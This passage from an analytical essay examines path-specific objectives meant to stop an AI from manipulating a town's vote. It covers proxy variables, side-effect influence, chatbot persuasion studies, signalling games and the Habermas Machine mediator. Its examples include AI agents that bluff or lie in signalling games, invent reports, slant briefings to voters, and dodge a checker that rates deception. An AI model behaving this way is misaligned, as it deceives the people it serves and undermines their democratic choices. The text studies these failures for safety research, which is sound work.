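1. Draw the random numbers that stand for everything outside the diagram, and save them.
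2. Run the town with the leaflet and record the vote.
3. Run it again with the same random numbers and the talk, and score this run using the recorded vote.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and average the scores.

A simulated steady town gives the talk a score of 1, and a simulated contrary town gives it 0.

This also works when the simulated residents are language models. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every possible next token. Adding a random amount from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choosing the token with the highest total produces each token with the probability the model assigns it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses this method to treat a language model as a causal model whose random factors are the added amounts. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It recovers random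 amounts that fit an existing text, changes the target grade in the prompt, and reuses the same amounts to generate a version of the text at the new grade. Designers could do the same with a simulated resident by changing the briefing in the prompt and keeping the random amounts the same.

However, the answer depends on how the programmers feed in the random numbers. Suppose a simulated resident uses a single word to name the proposal they understand, and the model rates "park" and "road" equally after either briefing. If the random amounts are 0.3 for "park" and 1.1 for "road", the resident says "road" after the leaflet, and replaying those amounts after the talk gives "road" again. The two answers match for every draw, so the method always produces a steady town. If the real town is contrary, the simulation gives the wrong score even though it agrees with every experiment anyone could run.

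Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that practical estimates will sometimes be inaccurate. Their state and policy baselines sample the assumed state from a distribution, which doesn't require matching draws. If the designers draw the assumed vote separately, it matches K half the time, and the leaflet and the talk both score 0.5 in both towns. With the 0.3-point saving, the AI always gives the talk, which is the wrong choice in the contrary town. But this error, like any wrong assumed vote, gives the AI no reason to influence the voters.

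### When public knowledge stands in for the vote

That reassurance depends on the AI correctly predicting its score under the assumed vote. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that an AI which learns from experience may mispredict this score in a way that brings back the manipulation. They were criticising Carey and colleagues' redesigned recommender, which scores posts by a model of the user's original opinions.

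Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons to players. An AI picks each new player's first opponent. If the player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, they may conclude that the weapon is the key to winning, and buy it. To stop this, the designers have the AI predict purchases from how the player ranked the weapons before the match, not after it.

This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the player's ranking of the two swords differs. If the original ranking is held fixed, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

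If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, a player who loses to it ranks maces higher and also starts learning how to use one. To score this match, the AI has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the weapons as before. It has never seen such a player. Its data fit equally well with the theory that rankings drive purchases and the theory that knowledge of the game does. If the AI learns the second theory, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching new players with mace owners.

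Even when an objective holds a vote fixed, the vote can have a stand-in of this kind. Suppose the town's AI gets its 6 points for a park and 10 for a road from a survey of residents' satisfaction, so it has to learn what satisfies them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that after a neutral briefing the public always understands the park and votes for it, and after a slanted one it always understands the road and votes for that. Slanting still loses the AI 0.5 points. The objective holds the vote fixed at the park, so to evaluate slanting, the AI has to predict how satisfied people would be with a park if they had learned only about the road.

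| What the AI thinks satisfies residents | Score for a neutral briefing | Score for a slanted briefing |
|---|---|---|
| The project the town voted for | 6 | 5.5 |
| The proposal the public understands | 6 | 9.5 |

Both beliefs fit all the data. An AI that holds the second slants its briefing just as it did under the original score. Even a small amount of confusion would be enough to cause this. If the AI's prediction puts a weight w on public knowledge and the rest on the vote, slanting scores 5.5 + 4w, which exceeds 6 when w is more than one eighth.

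Real data would be less tidy, since the park sometimes wins even after a slanted briefing. Armstrong and Gorman expect a learner with enough data to make some estimate from such cases, but they warn that the cases may be unrepresentative. In the game, the only players who learn about the mace without changing their ranking might be artists who don't notice which weapon is stronger and buy the mace because it looks good. The AI would then choose everybody's opponents based on a few artists. Similarly, the towns that choose a park after a slanted briefing may be full of people who love parks, so their satisfaction would be a poor guide to how satisfied a town would be if the briefing could have changed its vote.

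Carey and colleagues had already warned in their paper that the lack of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote that paper, replied to the critique by agreeing that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable is statistically linked to the score. He said the incentive captures whether controlling the variable is one of the agent's instrumental goals. To make this clearer, he and his colleagues renamed it an "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

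Koen Holtman, who had designed similar agents, defended the construction differently, pointing out that it was never meant to stop the AI from maximizing purchases or to remove its ability to influence rankings. If knowledge of the game is also a problem, designers can draw it as a separate variable and hold it at its original value. He thought this would also partly solve the problem of odd cases. But every further variable they hold fixed makes the AI worse at its job, and if they fixed enough of them, it would do no better than picking opponents at random.

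Everitt is right about the definition. In the town, the AI that slants its briefing has an instrumental control incentive over public knowledge and none over the vote, so the example doesn't contradict any theorem. But the voters still get the slanted briefing. Armstrong and Gorman's objection therefore still limits what the diagram can guarantee. Removing the path through the vote protects voters only if the AI's predictions don't use something else that stands in for the vote.

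The objection has less force when the designers can calculate the score themselves. If the rule is 6 points for a park and 10 for a road, the AI doesn't have to learn whether the vote or public knowledge affects the score, so it cannot confuse them. Experiments can also help here, though they couldn't with the steady and contrary towns. A council could give a slanted briefing, build a park anyway and see how satisfied people were, but doing this often would undermine the town's democracy.

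Holtman's remedy fits votes quite well. If the objective takes both public knowledge and the vote from the same default run, the AI only has to predict how people feel about a park when they have learned about it, and it has seen many examples of that. The remedy also solves the problem of the two towns. With K inside the cut, the leaflet and the talk both score 1 in either town, and there is no recanting witness left. The obvious drawback is that the AI is no longer rewarded for what the public learns.

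It is harder to know when enough variables have been separated from the vote. Newspaper coverage, turnout and the mood at public meetings also move with it, and an AI could use any of them as a proxy. The designers have to think of these variables in advance, because the AI's predictions may look accurate on every past vote even if it relies on a proxy.

### What simulated voters can supply

Simulations could help with these problems, but only if simulated voters respond to information and discussion much as real ones do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion.

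For each of six language models, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, matched to the panel by initial opinion, sex and age. The models knew each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

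| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Lowest and highest of the six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

Information made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five of the six models. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, so an AI that took its assumed vote from any of them would have prepared for the losing side. The models already contained information about the real poll's result, but this doesn't explain the mismatch, since giving the plant a made-up name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

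A more worrying finding for path-specific objectives is that the outcome hardly depended on agents seeing one another's contributions. When each agent could see only its own, the final shares differed from those after a debate by at most 9 points. Agents were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no named source. When they believed they had made the argument themselves, between 81% and 93% changed sides. Designers who want to cut the path from an AI through people's deliberation to their votes need a simulation in which influence passes along that path, but much of the change in opinion in these simulations had another source.

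The agents were also too alike. In a separate test with survey questions, Jang and colleagues compared simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region. Pairs of them picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, while pairs of real respondents did so 4% to 8% of the time. Rerunning the same random draws doesn't help much if the draws leave out most of the differences between people.

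Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found a related problem in simulations of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Each simulation had one agent per participant, starting from that person's answer before the discussion. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones, by 34 percentage points with the models in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always did. Solving a puzzle with a correct answer differs from voting, but town meetings also include people who say nothing and then vote.

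Later simulations may improve on those of Jang and colleagues, who ran their models with reasoning switched off, gave each agent only five facts about a person, and replaced three days of presentations, questions and moderated discussion with summaries and short debates. Shao's results suggest that switching reasoning on won't be enough. Even a perfect match with the panel wouldn't show that a simulation had the right answer for the steady and contrary towns, because each panel member went through the process only once.

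For now, designers would do better to take the assumed vote from polls of real people conducted before the AI acts. Jang and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for simulated voters, whose debates raise varied arguments on both sides. Before the real campaign begins, designers could read these debates for things that might move with the vote, such as a rumour about land prices or a worry about flooding, and decide whether to include them in the cut.

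## Influence on the vote that remains as a side effect

Even if the designers included every variable that varies with the vote in the cut, the AI's briefings would still reach the voters, because the cut changes only how the score is calculated.

Suppose the town's AI still loses 0.5 points for the extra work of slanting the briefing, but now also gains 1 point for saving planning time, because a slanted briefing lets it reuse a traffic study it already has.

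| | Neutral briefing | Slanted briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific score, using the assumed vote | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary score, using the real vote | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Park's real chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The path-specific AI slants its briefing, as in the earlier case where slanting added 0.1 points, and the voters hear exactly what an AI that wanted a road would have told them.

The objective does make slanting rarer. An ordinary AI gains 2 points through the vote by slanting, so it slants unless doing so loses it at least 2 points elsewhere. The path-specific AI slants only if doing so gains it points elsewhere. The two therefore behave differently when slanting loses a net 0 to 2 points outside the vote, and both slant when it gains points there.

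How often slanting is easier depends on the task. If the designers also gave the AI points for briefings that residents enjoy reading, the highest-scoring briefing might well be lively but one-sided. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem for recommender systems, where the content that most interests someone, given their current view of the world, may also radicalize them. They call such effects incentivized side effects and leave them to future work.

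### Impact incentives

The test for an instrumental control incentive does not detect this influence, because it counts only influence that serves as a means to a higher score. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, that also covers side effects. Carey and several co-authors also wrote up the chapter containing this definition as a paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

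It needs a baseline policy π′ to compare the agent with, and a distance function δ that measures how far apart two values of a variable are. Write W_π(ε) for the value that the variable W takes when the agent follows policy π and the random factors are ε. There is an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π,

δ(W_π(ε), W_π′(ε)) > c

for some ε, where c is a threshold above zero.

In the town example, the baseline is the neutral briefing, and the distance between two votes is 1 if their results differ and 0 if they match. With the saving in planning time, slanting the briefing is the only optimal policy. Slanting changes the result in moods 3 to 7, so the AI has an impact incentive on the vote for any threshold below 1. But it has no instrumental control incentive on the vote, because its score stays at 7.7 whatever the real vote is.

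The graphical tests differ in the same way. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the score. An impact incentive requires only that the decision affect both the variable and the score, which it can do along separate paths:

```
briefing → real vote → finished project
briefing → planning time → score
assumed vote → score
```

The diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible. If slanting the briefing saved no planning time, the AI would give the neutral briefing, which is the baseline, so there would be no impact.

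Whether a briefing has an impact depends on the baseline. If the baseline is silence, under which the park would win with probability 0.5, even the neutral briefing has an impact because it raises that probability to 0.7. So an impact incentive isn't always bad, and someone still has to decide which impacts are harmful. The lack of an impact incentive also doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave the vote alone. If both briefings scored the same, one optimal policy would match the baseline, so there would be no impact incentive under the definition, but the AI might still slant the briefing.

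Some researchers would not call this side effect an incentive, but Carroll and colleagues define incentives to include accidental side effects because that is the more conservative choice.

Whether a change in the vote counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey illustrates this with an example from Paul Christiano about a Q-learner, a system that learns to estimate each action's reward and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a Q-learner in the town has learned from real votes that slanting earns 8.7 points and neutrality 7.2. If the whole system counts as the agent, it slants because of what happens in the vote, and it has an instrumental control incentive. But if the agent is only the part that picks the larger number, its score is that number, which doesn't depend on how the town votes afterwards, so the change in the vote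 counts as a side effect.

The town gets the same slanted briefing under both descriptions. Carey warns that such a side effect may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective, so an auditor would do better to ask how the designers trained the estimates than which part of the system to call the agent. If the designers had trained them on the assumed vote, and slanting saved no planning time, the estimates would be 6.7 and 7.2, and the AI would stay neutral under either description.

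### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues observed leftover influence in their second experiment, which uses a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it draws some users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender, a small neural network, picks an article for each. Users are more likely to click if they are more interested in that type of article. A click earns the recommender 1 point and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they see, whether they click or not.

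Twenty of these environments ran side by side for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. People with predictable tastes are easier to serve, so this selection favours recommenders that make their users more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. In the path-specific versions, they selected recommenders by how well each would have done if users had held assumed preferences instead of their actual ones. These assumed preferences came from the three baselines already described.

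Each version ran with 100 random seeds. Preferences drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate as under the ordinary objective. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, so the method hardly affected the part of the world that the recommenders were allowed to use.

The drift did not stop, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because users come to like what they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift than random ones because they show people the same topics more often.

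The experiment also included context swapping, an earlier method by Krueger and colleagues that moves each recommender to a different environment at every step, so that it benefits less from changes it has caused. At first this slowed the drift, but only because the recommenders learned more slowly. Swapping also acted as a regularizer, keeping the networks from fitting too closely to the users in one environment. This made them more accurate, which eventually led to more drift. Similarly, an AI that learned to write clearer briefings would probably change more votes, even if it had no incentive to affect the result.

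The simulation assumed that users grow more interested in what they see. The experiment therefore shows that removing an incentive isn't enough when a state is unstable, but not that real people's preferences are unstable. It also can't show how much of the drift was harmful. Farquhar and colleagues calculated a "true" score for the barging experiment but not for this one, because they don't know which user preferences would be desirable.

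### Stable opinions and close results

Whether the town should worry about such drift depends on how stable its vote is. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences are fairly stable, partly because these preferences already withstand competitive pressure. Research on campaign advertising gives this some support. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another, the average advertisement moved it by 2.3 points in the less prominent races of 2018 and by 1.2 points in those of 2020. If deliberate persuasion has such small effects, one might expect accidental influence to have even smaller ones.

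The town's voters may be easier to persuade, however. Campaigns tend to have smaller effects on contests between famous candidates, about whom people have already made up their minds. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people also changed their views less when an AI argued against their own party. Few residents will have a settled opinion about a plot of land, and the parties may not have one either.

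A result can be fragile even when voters hold firm opinions. Suppose 1,001 people vote and the park beats the road by 506 to 495. If six park voters switch sides, the road wins by 501 to 500. If the park had instead won by 701 to 300, with voters just as firm in their opinions, overturning the result would take 201 switches. Six voters are only 0.6% of the electorate, a smaller share than any of those advertising studies found on average.

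The effect on the outcome also depends on whether the influences on voters point in the same direction. Suppose the AI's briefings lead 20 of the 1,001 voters to switch. If each of the 20 is equally likely to switch either way, most of the changes cancel out, and the 506–495 result flips with a probability of about 13%. If all 20 switch from the park to the road, it always flips. The winner of the 701–300 vote stays the same in both cases.

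The argument from competitive pressure is weaker when a single AI briefs the whole town. Political beliefs may hold up well when parties, newspapers and neighbours push people in different directions, but one AI could push everyone the same way. That might be harmless in a lopsided vote, but in a close one the designers would need to know that the AI's accidental influence was smaller than the margin, and they wouldn't know the margin in advance.

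### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Several researchers have measured whether people's views shift when they discuss politics with a chatbot that was not instructed to persuade them. In an early experiment, reported in *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters before the 2024 US presidential election, when Joe Biden was still a candidate. Of these, 695 had five exchanges with Claude-3-Opus, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4-Turbo about the policies of Biden and Donald Trump. The other 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot. Before and after, participants showed which way they leaned by dividing 100% between the two candidates.

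All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, whichever candidate the participant supported.

| Participants who talked to a chatbot | Leaning toward Biden before | Leaning toward Biden after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| Biden supporters | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| All | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's margin among these participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That figure exaggerates the change because they counted anyone who leaned even slightly toward a candidate as a full vote, so someone who moved from 50% to 51% became a Biden voter. The comparison with the control group gives a more cautious estimate: Biden's share rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

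Some details are worrying for a town that gets its briefings from an AI. The neutral participants moved most, and undecided people often settle a close vote. Participants who were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI moved by 2.6 points, compared with 1.0 for those who did not trust AI. Potter and colleagues caution that effects like these tend to fade, but if the briefing came on the eve of the vote, its effect would only have to last a day.

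The study could not establish why participants' preferences shifted. Llama-3 favoured Biden most strongly and had the largest effect on neutral participants, but it had the smallest effect on Trump supporters. Some Trump supporters disliked the bias they saw in the chatbots and moved further toward Trump.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered experiment, and its current version uses much newer models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3. The 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the experimenters randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute conversation with a chatbot or to no conversation, then asked whether they supported the proposal. Most of the chatbots were models that had given especially conservative or especially liberal answers on that topic in earlier tests. The experimenters told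 some to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Movement toward the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Models behaving naturally | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 points |
| Extra effect of instructions to argue | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | +10.6 points |
| All such conversations together | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | +3.5 points |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the models that behaved naturally had no detectable influence. The experiment was also precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had said in advance would matter. This is the best available evidence that political opinions are stable in the sense that a path-specific objective requires.

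The study doesn't establish that close results are stable. If the top of the first interval converts to percentage points at the same rate as the study's other estimates, it corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 points. Among 1,001 voters, that would be 14 people, more than twice the six needed to overturn the 506–495 vote.

The main comparison also can't detect a push that all the models share, because it sets conservative-leaning models against liberal-leaning ones and a shared push cancels out. Such a push is plausible, because every model that answered the study's survey questions for voters leaned Democratic. In a separate test on three open models, Aldahoul and colleagues traced much of this lean to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Potter and colleagues compared their chatbots with no chatbot, so they could detect a shared push. This may explain part of the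 difference between the two experiments' results, though the earlier experiment also asked about candidates instead of policies and used older models.

A path-specific objective would not remove this kind of lean, because the AI doesn't lean in order to gain anything through the vote. The lean would also be hard for the town to predict. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three AI judges classified the answers to 883 of them. Among ChatGPT's original answers, liberal ones outnumbered conservative ones by 6.3 percentage points. The gap was 23.5 points for Mistral Large 3 but only 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which often leaned conservative on war and liberal on criminal justice. The judges agreed only moderately, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a town that changed its supplier might also change the direction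 of its accidental influence, and a model's overall lean would be a poor guide to its lean on roads.

A shift in opinion isn't necessarily harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging chatbots' influence by comparing it with that of organised deliberation. In its preregistered experiment, people first gave their views on policy proposals from one of twelve topics. They then discussed the topic with a randomly assigned model, sending it between two and ten messages. The proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, so the experimenters could check whether people's views changed in the same way as those of citizens who had discussed the proposals with one another.

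By this standard, a briefing that moved the town toward a park would be acceptable if a well-run public meeting would have done the same. But a chatbot could produce the same average shift by giving people worse reasons. And for a new question, like what to do with the plot of land, somebody would have to hold the meeting first to make the comparison, and the town might then prefer to skip the briefing and vote after the meeting.

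### Why persuasion studies measure something else

Many more experiments have tested chatbots instructed to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a short video of a human advocate or an unrelated video. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of political values. These chatbots significantly changed people's attitudes. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed the easiest to convince, while some participants with more extreme views became more entrenched.

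Such experiments measure how manipulable opinions are, not how stable they are, and opinions could be both manipulable and stable, like the puzzle box. Large effects in persuasion studies are therefore a reason to want a path-specific objective rather than evidence against using one, because they show how much an AI could achieve if it gained from the vote.

Aldahoul and colleagues measured both properties in one experiment, and their results fit the puzzle box well. With only their instructions changed, the same models had no detectable effect when they behaved naturally and a large one when they argued for a side.

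The town's AI differs from both kinds of chatbot because nobody has told it to persuade, but it isn't left to behave naturally either. Training pushes it toward whichever briefing scores best on everything except the vote. If that briefing happens to be slanted, the AI will give it to every voter. Persuasion studies give some idea of how much damage this could do, but they can't show how often the best-scoring briefing will also be persuasive.

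To measure the influence that remains as a side effect, researchers could train one AI on an ordinary objective and another on a path-specific one, have each brief a separate group of real people before a vote, and give a third group the default briefing. The difference between the first two groups' votes would show how much influence the path-specific objective had removed, and the difference between the second and third would show how much was left. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using path-specific agents to study incentivized side effects, but they tried the objective only on simulated people.

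## When the AI's useful work has to pass through the vote

A town wants its AI to influence votes in some ways. For example, telling residents that a plot floods does good only if it can change how they vote, and a path-specific objective gives the AI no credit for that. The town loses more when more of the AI's useful work depends on influencing the vote.

The objective still rewards whatever work reaches the score by a path that it leaves open.

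| Task | How the work does good | What the objective still rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Building whatever won the vote | through the finished project | all of it |
| Drafting a plan and explaining it to voters | the plan through the finished project, the explanation through the vote | the drafting |
| Informing voters or mediating their discussion | through what people come to think and decide | none of it |

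The last row includes much of what governments already use AI for. Translation and sorting people's contributions, two of the most common uses in the OECD's survey, mostly support discussion.

For the middle row, suppose the AI drafts a plan for a footbridge, which the residents then accept or reject. If they accept it, a careful plan earns 10 points and a rough one earns 6. The AI loses 1 point for drafting carefully and 0.2 points for explaining the plan. Either plan passes with probability 0.5 without an explanation and 0.8 with one. The objective assumes a probability of 0.5 even if the AI explains the plan.

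| What the AI does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Rough plan, no explanation | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Careful plan, no explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rough plan, explained | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Careful plan, explained | 6.8 | 3.8 |

The path-specific AI drafts a careful plan and publishes it without explanation. How carefully it drafts also depends on the assumed vote. Care takes 1 point of effort and adds 4 points if the plan passes, so the AI takes care only when the assumed chance of passing is above 0.25. It writes only a rough draft of a proposal that looks unpopular, even if a careful draft would have persuaded people to support it.

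### Two flood defences

Now suppose the river floods the town, and residents have to choose between a wall and a storage basin upstream. Only one would work, and the AI knows which. The AI scores 1 if the town picks the one that works and 0 if not. Without a report from the AI, the town picks correctly with probability 0.5. An accurate report raises this to 0.9, and a false one lowers it to 0.1.

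When the vote is held at what it would have been without a report, telling the truth, lying and staying silent all score 0.5, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. If writing a report lowers the score by 0.05, staying silent scores highest.

It may seem that the designers simply chose the wrong default action. They could make an accurate report the default, so that the assumed chance of a correct choice is 0.9:

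| What the AI does | Real chance of a correct choice | Ordinary score | Path-specific score, silence as default | Path-specific score, accurate report as default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| False report | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The honest default raises every score by 0.4 and leaves their order unchanged, so the AI still does best by staying silent. It now gets credit for an accurate report whether or not it writes one, and its designers see a score of 0.9 while the town chooses correctly only half the time.

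The same thing happens with any default. If the score is f(V) − c(a), where V is the vote and c(a) is what action a costs the AI, the path-specific version is

E[f(V under the default)] − c(a).

The first term is the same for every action, so the AI picks the cheapest one. If it doesn't already know which defence works, it also has no reason to find out.

Requiring a report can make matters worse. An accurate report might take a day of calculations about the river and lower the AI's score by 0.05 points, whereas an invented one would lower it by 0.01. With silence as the default, the accurate report scores 0.45 and the invented one 0.49, so the AI invents its report. This is worse than saying nothing, which the designers would at least notice.

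If reports took no effort to write, an AI that already tended to write accurate ones might continue to do so, but the objective would do nothing to keep it honest.

### Two signalling games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) ran into this problem in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* when they tried path-specific objectives on two small games. In each game, a signaller knows something that a target does not, and the target sees the signaller's move before making its own.

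In the first, a war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target then attacks or holds back. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one. The signaller earns 2 points if the target holds back, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

An honest signaller makes the move that suits its type, and the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats. The signaller then earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points. If the signaller always defends, the target never attacks, and the average rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

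Sahbane and colleagues count this bluff as deception because the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, and the target has a false belief that the signaller does not share. They define these terms by behaviour so that a program can test for them. For example, the target believes the signaller is strong if the target acts as it would after seeing a strong signaller and would have acted differently after seeing a weak one. The signaller intends to prevent an attack if it would have settled for honest play had the target been certain not to attack.

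The path-specific algorithm removes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision and, during training, draws that decision from a preset distribution instead.

In the war game, the signaller can now affect only the 1 point for a suitable move, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Its moves are honest because honest moves happen to earn that point, which lies outside the cut path. If a weak signaller also earned the point by defending, it would always defend and mislead the target as before, though without intending to.

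In the second game, the target bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees the number and then names a number to the target. Usually the signaller gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). An ordinary agent learns to lie in those cases and tell the truth otherwise. The target still does best to follow its signals, since they are right 90% of the time.

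The signaller can score in this game only by influencing the target. Once the algorithm deletes the arrow representing that influence, every policy is equally good and the signaller learns nothing. The target then has to guess the number and is right a third of the time, which is worse than it would have done by listening to the dishonest signaller.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which leaves the score unchanged and rejects unsafe policies during training. The agent starts with a policy known to be safe. When training finds a better one, a program checks every possible setting of the game for a case that meets all three conditions of deception. If it finds none, the agent adopts the new policy, which also becomes the reference for later checks.

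| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | deceptive, highest score | deceptive, highest score |
| Path-specific objective | honest, best honest score | not deceptive, below the best honest score |
| Shielding | honest, best honest score | honest, best honest score |

Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy games. They are small enough to solve by hand, each lasts a single step, and the target's policy stays fixed while the signaller learns. The checker's exhaustive search might be impractical in anything larger. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether it reliably leads to good policies. The path-specific agent's failure in the betting game is less likely to be an artefact of the small scale, because it follows from the diagram. The agent would have the same problem in a larger game if every path to the score passed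 through the target.

A shield would work well for the flood defences if the town could build one. It would reject the false report, and the accurate report would score 0.85, compared with 0.5 for silence. But to recognise a false belief about the defences, the checker has to be able to identify which defence works, and a town with such a checker could use it to choose the defence directly. Shielding is more promising for claims that are easier to check than to discover.

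Shielding would also give the vote on the park less protection. A one-sided briefing of true facts about traffic might leave voters with no false beliefs, so the shield would allow it. And because shielding doesn't remove the AI's incentive to influence the vote, the AI gains from any deception the checker misses. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues similarly switched to tactics that the judge was worse at catching.

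### The Habermas Machine

The best-known real system whose whole output works through deliberation is the Habermas Machine, a mediator built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained it to write a "group statement" that the members of a small group would endorse as strongly as possible (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They ran their experiments in 2023 with versions of Chinchilla, a language model that is now long out of date.

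A typical group had five members and discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. The process went as follows:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A generative model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted how each person would rank the candidates, judging by the opinion that person had written.
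4. A ranked-choice voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
5. The group ranked several winners produced in this way and wrote critiques of their favourite, which the machine used to write revised statements.

The reward model was trained on earlier participants' rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, it performed better than a much larger general-purpose model.

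Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six to compare the machine with human mediators. One member of each group acted as the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In further experiments, participants favoured the revised statement over the first in 64% to 68% of their final choices.

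Participants' opinions also changed. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not grow in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

Shifts like these could decide a vote. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people shifted toward whichever side the machine's statements favoured, which is some evidence against a bias in the machine. But the assembly had no comparison group without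 a mediator, so we can't tell how far the same people would have moved in an ordinary discussion.

### What would be left of its objective

Nobody appears to have trained a mediator like this on a path-specific objective. The effects such an objective would still reward depend on which paths of influence the designers exclude.

If they cut out only a later public vote on the issue, the objective doesn't change. The machine's score comes from endorsement of its statement, so any effect it has on that vote is already a side effect.

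If the designers exclude the AI's influence on participants' opinions, the AI has to write a statement that people would have endorsed with the opinions they held beforehand. Suppose one statement sets out what a group already agrees on, and another includes a minority argument that changes several minds. People would have rated the first 5 out of 7 and the second 4, but after thinking about the argument they rate the second 6. The second statement scores higher under the original objective, while the first scores higher under the path-specific one. Choosing the first hurts the group if the argument was good and helps it if the argument was a trick, but the path-specific objective gives the same scores in both cases.

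The Habermas Machine already does part of this, since its reward model starts from opinions that people wrote before they saw any statement. But the model learned from rankings that people gave after reading the statements. If a statement persuaded people as they read it, their rankings would reflect that, and the model could learn to favour persuasive statements.

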